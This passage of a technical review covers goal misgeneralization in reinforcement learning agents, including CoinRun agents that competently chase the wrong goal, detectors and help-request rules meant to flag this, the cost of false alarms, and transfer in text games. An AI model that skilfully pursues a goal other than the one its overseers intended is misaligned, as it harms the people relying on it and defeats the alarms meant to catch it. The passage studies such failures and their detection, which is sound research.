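A false-positive rate of 12.8% may sound tolerable, but its cost depends on how rare anomalies are. Let p be the share of steps that are anomalous. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged steps that are really anomalous is

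0.95p / (0.95p + 0.128(1 − p)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of steps are anomalous. Neither study estimates how often faults occur in practice. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are anomalous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 12.8% of the 9,900 normal steps, or about 1,267. Only 95 of the 1,362 flagged steps, or about 7%, are anomalous.

| Share of steps that are anomalous | Share of flagged steps that are real |
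|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

The matched-time comparison uses equal numbers of normal and anomalous steps, as in the top row. A detector that scores very well in this comparison can therefore still produce mostly false alarms in a system where anomalies are rare. If 1% of steps are anomalous and the detector catches 95% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten flagged steps to be real anomalies.

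A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer anomalies. The ACTI study set its threshold from normal data, and about 5% of normal steps triggered an alarm. Even if the detector caught every anomalous step, only 17% of flagged steps would be anomalous.

The calculation gives the detector an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. To find the false-positive rate at which it catches 95% of anomalous steps, the researchers set a threshold using the scores of those steps. The threshold differs from one fault to another, so an engineer who doesn't know which fault will occur can't set it in advance.

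The calculation is too harsh in another respect, because it treats each step as a separate decision. Most faults persist, so an operator could wait for a run of flagged steps before intervening. This helps less if false alarms also come in runs, as they probably do with ACTI, because each score is an average over 20 steps and neighbouring scores share most of their data.

### Changes missing from the tests

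Both studies by Mittag and colleagues inject faults into sensors, actions or dynamics in simulators, one fault at a time and from a fixed step onwards. Real equipment can develop two faults at once, or one so gradually that nobody can tell when it began.

The normal test episodes also come from the same environment as the calibration episodes, so the false-positive rates don't measure how often a detector would flag a harmless change like the one in the reworded kitchen.

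The scores also don't depend on whether a fault affects the agent's performance. The ACTI study rates a fault's strength by how much it changes the data, so a fault that ruins the agent's performance can count as weaker than one the agent handles easily.

Neither study tests a moved goal, as in CoinRun, or a changed instruction, as in the pear kitchen. Both changes leave the dynamics unchanged. Detectors that score prediction errors do best on several of the changes to dynamics in these benchmarks, but a high AUROC on those changes is no evidence that the detectors would respond when the agent's skills still work and only the right goal is different.

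## Whether an alarm comes before the mistake

When the coin in CoinRun has been moved, a detector is useful only if its alarm sounds while the agent can still turn towards the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this happens. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied requests for help in agents that pursue the wrong goal.

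### Requests for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. The weak agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers then ran the weak agent on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a rule determined whether the weak agent should ask for help. If so, the expert chose the action for that one step. An episode earned 10 points if the agent got the coin and 0 otherwise. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds.

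An agent that asks the expert for help at every step would do as well as the expert, so its score has to be considered together with how often it asks. Trinh and colleagues plotted the average score against the percentage of steps on which the agent asked for help. They compared rules for when to ask by their scores at equal percentages.

They first tried five rules based on the weak agent's action probabilities, expecting the agent to be less decided in unfamiliar situations. The policy network gives each action a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The agent asked for help if one of these conditions held:

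- The highest probability was below a threshold.
- The highest logit was below a threshold.
- The probability of the action it had drawn was below a threshold.
- The logit of that action was below a threshold.
- The entropy of the probabilities was above a threshold.

Converting logits to probabilities can discard information. With two actions, logits of 5 and 1 give the first action a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of 2 and −2, even though the highest logit is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

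The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded on training levels. For example, with the threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent would ask on the 20% of training steps where its preference was weakest.

With all five rules, the weak agent scored higher than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the rules did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may become unsure only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end with the usual reward.

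The request rates also suggest that these signals barely respond to the moved coin. With the threshold at the pth percentile of training values, the agent asked on very nearly p% of steps in the new levels. A detector that flags the same share of old and new steps at every threshold has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling them apart. This standard is strict, since many steps in a new level look just like steps in training.

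Next, they scored the observations with Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network g to map normal observations x as close as possible to a central point c. The anomaly score is the distance from that centre, here squared,

z = ‖g(x) − c‖².

They fitted it to observations from the weak agent's play on training levels. One version received the raw image, and the other received the weak agent's features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its policy network. They hoped the score would rise as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level.

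Both versions of Deep-SVDD did better than the five action-based rules, though the raw-image version only barely did. Trinh and colleagues then tried asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, which clearly beat the action-based rules and roughly matched Deep-SVDD. The Deep-SVDD version that used the agent's features spread its requests over the whole level, but they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

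Timing can explain why random requests do so well. Suppose an episode has 60 steps on the way to the wall and 40 in front of it, and the agent gets the coin if the expert acts on at least one of three specific steps on the way. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps gets help on at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An agent that makes all 20 of its requests at the wall gets help on none of the three. Late help still has some value in CoinRun, because the expert can lead the agent back, but the weak agent is likely to head right again once it stops asking.

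A higher score doesn't prove that the agent asked at the right moment, because agents also pick up coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent therefore probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

### Two helpers trained on the test levels

To see how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the levels with random coin positions. Each helper was a policy that chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One received the image as input, and the other received only the weak agent's features. Neither helper would be available in most real applications, where nobody can train on the situations the agent will meet.

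Both helpers scored far higher than every other method. They also outscored the expert playing alone, so the weak agent must sometimes choose better actions than the expert. The two helpers' requests followed different patterns.

| What the helper saw | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The weak agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

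The helper that received the image consistently called on the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper that received only features tended to call on the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. The coin lay on a ledge in many levels, so this was a good strategy even without information about the coin.

Trinh and colleagues concluded that the rules based on the weak agent's features triggered requests for help so late because those features don't capture the coin's existence. But the second helper's high score shows that the features are good enough to decide when help is useful, provided that someone trains the helper with rewards from the test levels. A detector fitted only to normal play can't learn to trigger requests at ledges.

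### The argument from missing features

The explanation can be set out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The variant differs from training in one feature, the position of the coin.
2. The agent's representation discards this feature.
3. Therefore no score computed from that representation can respond to the change.

Let x be an observation, x′ the same observation with the coin moved, and f the function from observations to the agent's features. If f(x) = f(x′), then

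h(f(x)) = h(f(x′))

for every possible score h. This covers Deep-SVDD on the agent's features. It also covers all five action-based rules, because the network computes its action probabilities from the same features.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only for a single moment. After the agent runs past the coin, it reaches the wall and stays there, which never happened in training. A score can reflect that, and the action-based rules apparently did. The same can happen in the kitchen game. Suppose the apple is on the table, but the agent encodes only whether the fridge door is open. Its features for the opening screen are then the same as in training. It opens the fridge and enters "take apple from fridge", and the game continues, although in training it always ended at this point. A detector that keeps track of time could now raise an alarm, with one command left to take the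 apple from the table. If the game allowed only two commands, the alarm would come too late.

The first premise is only roughly true of CoinRun. Moving the coin also removes it from the end of the level, and the expert's actions may take the agent to places it would not have reached alone. These extra differences give a detector more to respond to, but mostly later in the episode.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Trinh and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as training a simple classifier to detect the coin's presence from the features. Their evidence is that the second helper's requests seemed unrelated to the coin, but this helper made requests about twice as often without the coin as with it. The ledges may explain the difference, or the features may contain a little information about the coin. A helper that already does well by making requests at ledges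 would also gain little from using that information.

The original coin experiment suggests that such a trace exists. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one. An agent's actions depend on the image only through its features, so those agents' features must have contained some information about the coin. The weak agent's features may also contain some, though probably little that is usable.

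Theoretical work on supervised learning makes the premise plausible in a more general form. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers classifiers trained on a single domain, such as medical images. Let x_d be the part of an input that identifies its domain and z the representation that the classifier learns. The paper's main result is that training leads to

I(x_d; z) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The classifier keeps what separates the classes and discards what marks an image as medical, so a detector built on z can't recognise an image from elsewhere. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a related result for models that learn without labels. Detection is guaranteed to fail if the learning objective is independent of the labels that define what counts as in distribution.

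Both theorems assume a model that compresses its input as far as its objective allows. Nobody has shown that a PPO agent does this after a finite amount of training, so the theorems support the second premise but don't establish it.

The variety of the training levels also matters. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and it then handled coins anywhere in the level. That agent must represent the coin to pursue it, but it no longer needs an alarm for moved coins.

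### The coin in the raw image

The image still contains the coin even if the agent's network ignores it, so a detector with its own network could use that information. The image-based helper proves that the image contains enough information. But Deep-SVDD on raw images barely beat the action-based rules.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is too small. If it covered 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, moving it would directly change less than 1% of the image, whereas a new background could change most of it. Training levels already vary in background, ground colour and monsters, so a pixel-based score has to tolerate much larger differences than a moved coin.

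Deep-SVDD itself may also discard the coin's position. Its training favours networks that map all normal images to nearly the same point, and nothing in normal play requires the network to keep that information. The image-based helper did better because rewards on the test levels trained it to take the coin into account.

*Domain Feature Collapse* reports that a filter built on representations from a network pretrained on other data fixes the failure in classifiers. Trinh and colleagues did not try this approach in CoinRun, but it might work there if the pretrained network represents small objects and the detector doesn't also flag every new background.

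Trinh and colleagues studied one game and one training algorithm. They used 1,000 seeds to vary the levels but tested only one trained network as the weak agent. This matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents that differ only in their random seed can prefer different objects. Trinh and colleagues also conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture whatever is not immediately relevant to reward, and that a good rule for asking must be tailored to the training algorithm. Both are reasonable hypotheses, but testing them would require a second algorithm.

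### Yielding control in 19 environments

Several of the same researchers then tested requests for help much more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They study an agent, called the novice, that has mastered its training tasks but never met an expert. At test time the tasks are different and an expert is available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert controls the novice's body, so it has to choose when to return control to the novice as well as when to hand it to the expert. The policy can use the observation and the novice's internal features but gets no information about how the expert makes decisions.

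This benchmark subtracts α · R̄ from the score for each step under the expert's control, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in an average episode of 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, the deduction is 0.1 per expert step. A novice that earns 8 points with 20 expert steps then scores 6, while handing the whole task to the expert scores 5. With α = 1, handing over the whole task scores 0. Danesh and colleagues measure performance across a range of α values because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

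Any rule for when to ask an expert for help needs a threshold, which is difficult to choose without test tasks or an expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate both. They train a deliberately weak novice on a small number of training tasks and let the real, fully trained novice play the expert. They then pick the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks and use it at test time. The method requires a rough estimate of how badly the real novice will do on the test tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't build a realistic weak novice.

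The first version of the study compared 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 tasks with a simulated robot arm. Methods with a simulated threshold came first in 14 environments. No single method was best in more than three, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. When the researchers replaced the candidate policies with ones trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They blame the simplicity of the usual rules, which compare one number with a threshold.

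They also compared inputs for policies trained on the test tasks. Adding the raw observation to the novice's features or action probabilities helped in 15 of the 19 environments. They infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

The larger study therefore confirms the practical finding from CoinRun that simple signals from the agent's network are unreliable and random requests are hard to beat. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because its CoinRun test changes the difficulty of the levels without deliberately changing the coin's position. The novice may therefore fail because it lacks skill, and a signal of hesitation is more likely to detect that kind of failure than an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

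*EAPO*, a training method for language models, removes one of the difficulties by making experts available during training, and it rewards the model for learning when and how to consult them. But in the evaluation the model solves mathematics problems on its own, so the results don't show whether it would ask at the right moment in an unfamiliar situation.

### A guarantee and its condition

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically what an agent would need in order to ask for help in time. The agent starts with no knowledge, can make irreparable errors and can ask a mentor what to do. In a new state, it first works out which action it would take, then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor recommended that action. If the distance between the two states is greater than a threshold ε, it asks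 the mentor.

They prove that, over a long enough period, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the share of steps with a request falls to zero. A smaller ε tightens the limit on harm but requires more requests. With their choice of ε, the number of requests over T steps grows at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for states with many dimensions.

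The proof depends on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π(s) the mentor's action. For all states s and s′, and some constant L,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Advice from a very similar state must be almost as safe as advice for the current one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be close together on a scale of size but need different treatment, so a suitable encoding would place them far apart.

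The weak agent's features may violate this assumption. If two situations differ only in the coin's position and the features do not encode it, the distance between them is 0. The inequality then requires the expert's action in one to be exactly as good in the other, but it is not when the expert would stop for the coin in one and run on in the other. No value of ε or L can fix this. Plaut and colleagues also cite a proof that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even under otherwise favourable conditions. The guarantee therefore does not solve the problem that the CoinRun experiment exposed, which is how to find a distance measure that reflects the relevant change.

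### Responses to an alarm

After an alarm, an agent can stop, hand over to an expert, switch to a more cautious policy or gather information before it continues. The best choice depends on the probability q that the current plan will fail. The next table uses invented penalties: 100 for a failure, 10 for stopping and giving up the task, 5 for using an expert, 2 for the time lost to a cautious policy and 1 for a check. The expert fails 2% of the time, and the cautious policy prevents half of all failures. The check always reveals whether the plan would fail. If it would, the agent hands over to the expert.

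| Response | Expected cost | q = 1% | q = 7% | q = 50% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100q | 1.0 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Stop | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Hand over | 5 + 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Cautious policy | 2 + 50q | 2.5 | 5.5 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Check, then decide | 1 + 7q | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

If most alarms are false, the best response is to ignore them or to check. About 7% of alarms were genuine in the previous section's example with rare faults, and at that rate handing over is no better than carrying on. Handing over becomes the best response only when failure is very likely. Checking looks attractive here because it is assumed to take little effort and to be perfectly reliable, which requires someone to know what to look for. Trinh and colleagues describe earlier agents that gather information by learning about the objects around them or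 by asking questions in natural language.

The cost and quality of help also change over time. If the expert in the example is tired and fails 10% of the time, handing over costs 15, which is now more than stopping. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticise most earlier work for treating an expert's reliability as fixed, and train a system to predict it from the expert's recent results. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and Bishop (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, propose ways for a learner to infer when an expert is ineffective or compromised. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with limited capacity, where the cost of a request depends on how many cases are already waiting. A detector with many false alarms can therefore raise the cost of help for the cases that need it.

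In the CoinRun study, the expert took over for one step at a time, which would be impractical for a human supervisor. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer handovers, and agents that learn from the help they get so they need less later.

A cautious policy needs no expert at the time of the alarm, but someone has to supply the policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that two existing methods that offer safety guarantees without outside help assume the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, can observe safety costs, and is reset periodically.

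All the costs in the table assume that the alarm comes before the failure. An agent can go back for a coin it has run past, but a robot arm can't retrieve an object it has pushed onto the floor. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train agents to detect and avoid such irreversible states, and to request help if they enter one anyway. This means a person doesn't have to watch the robot all the time, but the request still comes after the failure.

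## Transfer between text games

A CoinRun level contains no explanation of what the agent should collect. In a text game, the goal can be written out, as in the pear kitchen's instruction, and an agent that understood the words might need neither an alarm nor an expert. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tested whether reinforcement learning agents could use text this way in games that were new to them. The networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the scores are poor evidence of what current systems can do. But the experiments distinguish several reasons why an agent can fail even when it has the right information.

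### What text adds to the problem

In a parser-based game, such as *Zork*, the player types commands freely and the game's interpreter parses them. In a choice-based game, the player picks each command from a list.

If a player can type any command of up to four words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are about a trillion possible actions, compared with four in the kitchen game. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) note in *TextWorld* that an interpreter recognises only a tiny fraction of what a player could type, and that only some of the recognised commands change anything. Common sense narrows the search. If the description mentions a tree, a player can probably climb it or chop it down, but not eat or drive it. The experiments below mostly avoid this difficulty because the agents choose from a list of candidate commands or moves.

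Much of the game's state is also hidden. The text describes only the current room and what the player carries, so an agent that finds a locked blue chest has to remember whether it saw a blue key three rooms earlier. The replies can be ambiguous too, since a game may print "Taken" whether the player has picked up a key or an apple. Rewards are rare, and even a player who follows the best route typically earns points only once every 10 to 20 steps.

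The same meaning can also appear in different words. Changing the colour of a wall in a video game leaves most of the picture similar, but "fridge" and "refrigerator" are separate entries in a network's vocabulary. A network that starts from random weights starts with unrelated representations of them. It has to learn from rewards that they mean the same thing, and it can't do that if one of them never occurs in training.

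### Six games written for people

In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, Zelinka (2018) ran an early test of transfer with six choice-based games, most of them short. The games had little in common. In *Star Court*, for example, the player stands trial in the distant future, while another game is *Cat Simulator 2016*. The agent was a small network that read the description along with each listed command, one at a time, and estimated the return from choosing that command. It normally chose the command with the highest estimate.

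Zelinka trained the agent on five games and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each game in turn. The learning curves on the unseen game were flat, which means that further training on the other five had hardly any effect. Zelinka's follow-up paper, *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (2018), gives final scores for the same agent and games under several kinds of training. The second column of the table shows the percentage of each game's vocabulary that also occurs in at least one other game.

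| Game | Shared words | Random choices | Trained on the other five | Trained on this game alone | Trained on the other five, then this one | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saving John* | 68.4% | −8.6 | −11.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| *Machine of Death* | 56.0% | −10.8 | −15.1 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 21.0 |
| *Cat Simulator 2016* | 79.4% | −0.6 | 5.7 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| *Star Court* | 33.7% | −11.6 | −13.2 | −2.2 | −13.3 | −8.2 |
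| *The Red Hair* | 92.3% | −11.4 | −10.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| *Transit* | 72.7% | −10.1 | −10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

Only the fourth column measures zero-shot transfer. The agent did clearly better than random choices in *Cat Simulator 2016* and worse in three other games. The same network found the best possible policy in four of the games when it could train on them, so the low scores don't reflect a weak learner.

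Zelinka attributes the poor transfer mostly to a lack of shared words and phrases. Missing words can't be the whole explanation, because the agent scored close to random in *The Red Hair* although 92.3% of its vocabulary occurred in the other games. According to the thesis, transfer also suffers because a choice that earns a good ending in one game can be a bad one in another, and because each game involves so few decisions that one mistake can spoil the ending.

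*The Red Hair* also shows the difference between zero-shot transfer and a head start in learning. Once the pre-trained agent began training on this game, it found the best policy immediately. Knowing the words apparently helped it learn from rewards, but didn't help it choose the right actions before it had received any. In most of the other games, pre-training on five games slowed learning, and in the two most complex ones it lowered the final score.

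An agent trained on all six games at once scored 21.0 in *Machine of Death*, close to the estimated maximum of 21.4. It scored 15.4 when trained on that game alone. Zelinka suggests that the agent used information from the other games. But its training included *Machine of Death*, so the score is not evidence of how it would perform in unseen games.

A milder test of transfer keeps the same game but paraphrases its commands. Ji He and colleagues wrote such a version of *Machine of Death*, and their agent's score fell only slightly, from 11.2 to 10.5. Zelinka could not reproduce this consistently. Training runs that scored almost the same in the original game differed widely in the paraphrased one, and on average the agent had some success in only one of the game's three storylines. Random choices earned a positive score in 8.12% of 10,000 episodes of the original game, so a single good run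 is weak evidence that an agent understands the text.

### New games and new instances of a game

Zelinka's agent had only five training games, each with its own characters, objects and goal, so it is unsurprising that it did not do well. Even CoinRun agents trained on few levels often failed new levels from the same generator. A person who plays *Star Court* after *Cat Simulator 2016* relies on knowledge of courtrooms that they could not have learned from the earlier game.

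Transfer to a new instance of the same game is easier. The commands, rules and overall aim stay the same, while the layout, objects or recipe change. In a contextual decision process, each instance is a context from the same family. Côté and colleagues built TextWorld to generate such families. The user sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the number of synonyms, and the program builds a world with a reachable goal and the text describing it. The same kind of container may be called a chest in one game and a cabinet in another. An experimenter can therefore vary one property between training and test while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible with a set of unrelated stories.

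According to *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the earliest studies focused on one particular game, and TextWorld made it possible to train on large batches of similar games and test on unseen ones. Jericho, the other widely used platform, instead collects 33 existing adventure games, including *Zork*. Researchers commonly report the average score over the last 100 training episodes in each game. This score measures how well an agent learns a difficult game, but it is sometimes mistaken for evidence of transfer.

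### Cooking from unfamiliar recipes

In one popular family of generated games, the agent has to search the house for the ingredients in a recipe, prepare each one as instructed and then make the meal. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2022) sorted such games by difficulty in *Perceiving the World*. The simple games averaged about 1.5 ingredients and one preparation step, and the medium ones had three of each.

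Xu and colleagues' agent breaks the task down with yes-or-no questions. One module decides whether each subtask on a list is currently available. For example, "dice apple" is unavailable until the agent has the apple. The agent picks an available subtask, and a second module decides which commands are relevant to it, discarding "take beef" if the subtask is to fry chicken. A third module chooses among the remaining commands. The researchers trained the two question-answering modules on simple games that people had played and labelled. They then froze these modules and trained only the third by reinforcement learning, on medium or hard games.

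The paper compares this agent with GATA, which works from a graph of the game's objects and their relations, and with an agent that had learned to imitate people playing simple games. The next table gives the agents' scores on games they had not trained on, as a share of the maximum score. All the reinforcement learning took place on medium games.

| Agent | Prior training on simple games | New medium games | New simple games |
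|---|---|---|---|
| Question-guided agent | Yes | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GATA | No | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Imitation agent, before reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Imitation agent, after reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Most of the difference between the question-guided agent's score of 0.80 on simple games and GATA's 0.32 may come from prior training rather than from asking questions. The question-guided agent had been trained on labelled simple games, while GATA had not. The imitation agent, which had the same prior training, reached 0.76 without any reinforcement learning.

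GATA did worse on the simple games than on the medium ones, even though the simple games had fewer ingredients and needed about half as many steps. A simpler game can evidently be harder for an agent if it is less like the training games. GATA may have learned routines that suit recipes with three ingredients, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

The last two rows of the table show that reinforcement learning can also reduce an agent's ability. After training on medium games, the imitation agent was worse at both kinds of game. Xu and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the agent having learned from the simple games, where only one subtask was available at a time, to look for a single correct subtask. Medium games offered about two on average. The question-guided agent judged every subtask separately, and freezing its modules kept later training from overwriting what they had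 learned.

The frozen modules still made mistakes. When Xu and colleagues replaced both with modules that always answered correctly, the agent solved all the medium games and earned nearly 80% of the points in the hard ones, up from 53%.

### Old solutions for new objects

An agent can also transfer a solution by adapting it to new objects. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021) gave agents a memory of commands that had led to a reward. They tested the agents in TextWorld Commonsense, a family of household games in which the agent puts misplaced objects where they belong.

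Suppose the agent earned a point in training for "put dirty plate in dishwasher", and it now has a dirty shirt and a washing machine, neither of which it has met before. The method works as follows:

1. For each valid command, such as "put dirty shirt in washing machine", the agent summarises the part of the game state around the objects in the command as a short code.
2. It finds the stored command whose code is most similar. The similarity is the share of positions at which the two codes agree, so 7-2-5-1 and 7-2-5-9 have a similarity of 0.75.
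3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent keeps the pattern of the old command, "put X in Y", and fills in the new objects.
4. It carries out the resulting command with the highest similarity. If it finds no valid one, an ordinary neural agent chooses instead.
5. After a reward, it stores its most recent commands and their codes.

The test had two versions, one with the objects from training and one with entirely new ones. On the hardest games, scores with new objects were on average 35% lower for agents without a memory, but only 6% lower for agents with one.

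| Agent, hardest games | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural agent | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| The same agent with a memory | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Random choices with a memory | 0.33 | 0.31 |

With new objects, an agent that combined the memory with random choices did better than any neural agent without a memory, which suggests that the neural agents had mostly learned facts about particular objects. But the best score in the table is only 0.42, so the memory preserved modest skill. The games also suit the method unusually well, because every rewarded command involves one object and one location. In a simpler version, where the code described just one of the objects in the command, the agent needed only about one more step to finish the hardest games with new objects.

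The codes also depend on knowledge from outside the games. The agent represents each object with BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text, which tends to give words with related meanings similar representations. If words were represented by random numbers instead, the agent would have little basis for matching a shirt with a plate.

An agent that retrieves old solutions is still repeating them, which works only if similar situations call for similar commands. In the kitchen where the apple is on the table, the closed fridge looks as it did in training, so "open fridge" could have a higher similarity than "take apple from table". The agent would then start by opening the fridge, although the text on the screen gives the apple's location. The method does not separately check whether the old solution still makes sense.

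### A manual with changing roles

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) showed that even a lot of training may not be enough for an agent to learn to use a description of what has changed. Its environment, MESSENGER, is a grid world with a written manual, not a pure text game. The agent has to fetch a message from one character or object and bring it to another, the goal, while avoiding enemies. The manual describes the role of each character or object in free-form English. The mage may be the goal in one game and an enemy in another, and the two games can look identical on the grid, so the agent has to use the manual.

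Hanjie and colleagues collected over 5,000 descriptions from crowdworkers, who might call a plane a jet, an airliner or a flying machine. The agent sees each character or object on the grid only as an arbitrary symbol and isn't told which symbol is the plane. It trains on 44 games, then plays test games in which the characters or objects that hold the message or serve as the goal never had that role in training. For example, a mage that is the goal in a test game was never the goal in training.

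The table gives the percentage of games won in the first two stages of difficulty. In stage 1, the agent only has to reach the correct one of three nearby characters or objects, none of which move. In stage 2, they can move, and the agent has to fetch the message and deliver it.

| Agent | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 |
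| Word counts | 84 | 66 | 69 | 41 |
| EMMA | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Given the correct matches | 97 | 97 | 96 | 87 |

The agent txt2π, a leading method at the time, mastered the training games but lost almost every test game. An agent that walked to one of the three entities at random would win a third of the time, and txt2π scored far below that in stage 1. This suggests that it went competently to the wrong one, perhaps because it still acted on the roles from training. That would be a form of goal misgeneralisation, though win rates alone can't establish it.

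A further control shows that poor reading was not the only cause. Hanjie and colleagues gave one agent the roles directly as a list of symbols, so it had no language to interpret. The agent won 89% of the training games in stage 1 but less than a fifth of the test games.

An agent can use a game's manual perfectly in training and still fail in a new game. Suppose the training games include a dog as the goal and a mage as an enemy. An agent can learn the general rule "approach whatever the manual describes as the goal". It can also learn a separate rule for each pairing, such as "if the dog is the goal, approach the dog" and "if the mage is an enemy, avoid the mage". Both solutions depend on the manual and earn full reward in training. In a test game where the mage is the goal, the general rule still applies, but an agent that learned separate rules has none for this pairing. It may even avoid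 the mage because the mage was an enemy in training. Which solution an agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

EMMA, the agent that Hanjie and colleagues designed, makes the general rule easier to learn. It computes a query vector q from each symbol on the grid, and a key vector k and a value vector v from each description in the manual. The weight of description i is

γᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

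where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the descriptions. The agent then replaces the symbol on the grid with the weighted sum

x = Σ γᵢvᵢ.

If the scaled products for three descriptions are 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so x consists almost entirely of the first description's value. The part of the network that chooses moves receives x instead of the symbol. After the network learns to match symbols with descriptions and extract the role, it represents a mage that is the goal much as it represents any other goal, so the agent can apply what it learned with the dog.

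EMMA learned these matches from game rewards alone. The agent in the second row of the table matched words to symbols by counting how often they appeared together. That works when a character appears with different characters in different games. But some groups in MESSENGER, such as the mage, the orb and the sword, always appear together, so counting can't determine which word matches which symbol. In stage 2, this agent won 85% of the training games with varied groups but only 22% of those with fixed groups. EMMA won about 95% of both.

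EMMA won 75% of stage 2 test games when the manual used unfamiliar synonyms, but only 33% when it left out one description, which a careful reader could often have worked out by elimination. In stage 3, two descriptions can refer to identical-looking mages, one fleeing and the other chasing the agent, so the agent has to match each description to a character by its movement. EMMA won 22% of the training games and 10% of the test games in this stage, while expert human players won 84%. An agent given the correct matches won 80% of the test games, so the main obstacle was connecting the text with what was happening on the grid.

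EMMA also succeeds partly because its designers knew that a character's identity should matter only for finding the right description, and they built the agent that way. Such an agent would have trouble in a game where mages and dogs had to be handled differently for reasons the manual left out.

### Fine-tuning on game reward

Pretrained language models offered a less specialised way to give agents knowledge of word meanings. Researchers commonly connected such a model to an agent and then fine-tuned the model's weights on game rewards. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this fine-tuning preserved the knowledge that made the model useful. They used the household games from TextWorld Commonsense and the first *Zork* game from Jericho.

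The first experiment compared agents that turned text into numbers in different ways, keeping any pretrained language model fixed. One agent used a hash function, which assigns an effectively random vector to each text, so replacing "fridge" with "refrigerator" in a description produces an unrelated vector. Another used pretrained word vectors, and two more used the language models ALBERT and RoBERTa. The table gives their scores on household games of medium difficulty.

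| Text representation | Familiar vocabulary | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | 0.58 | 0.15 |
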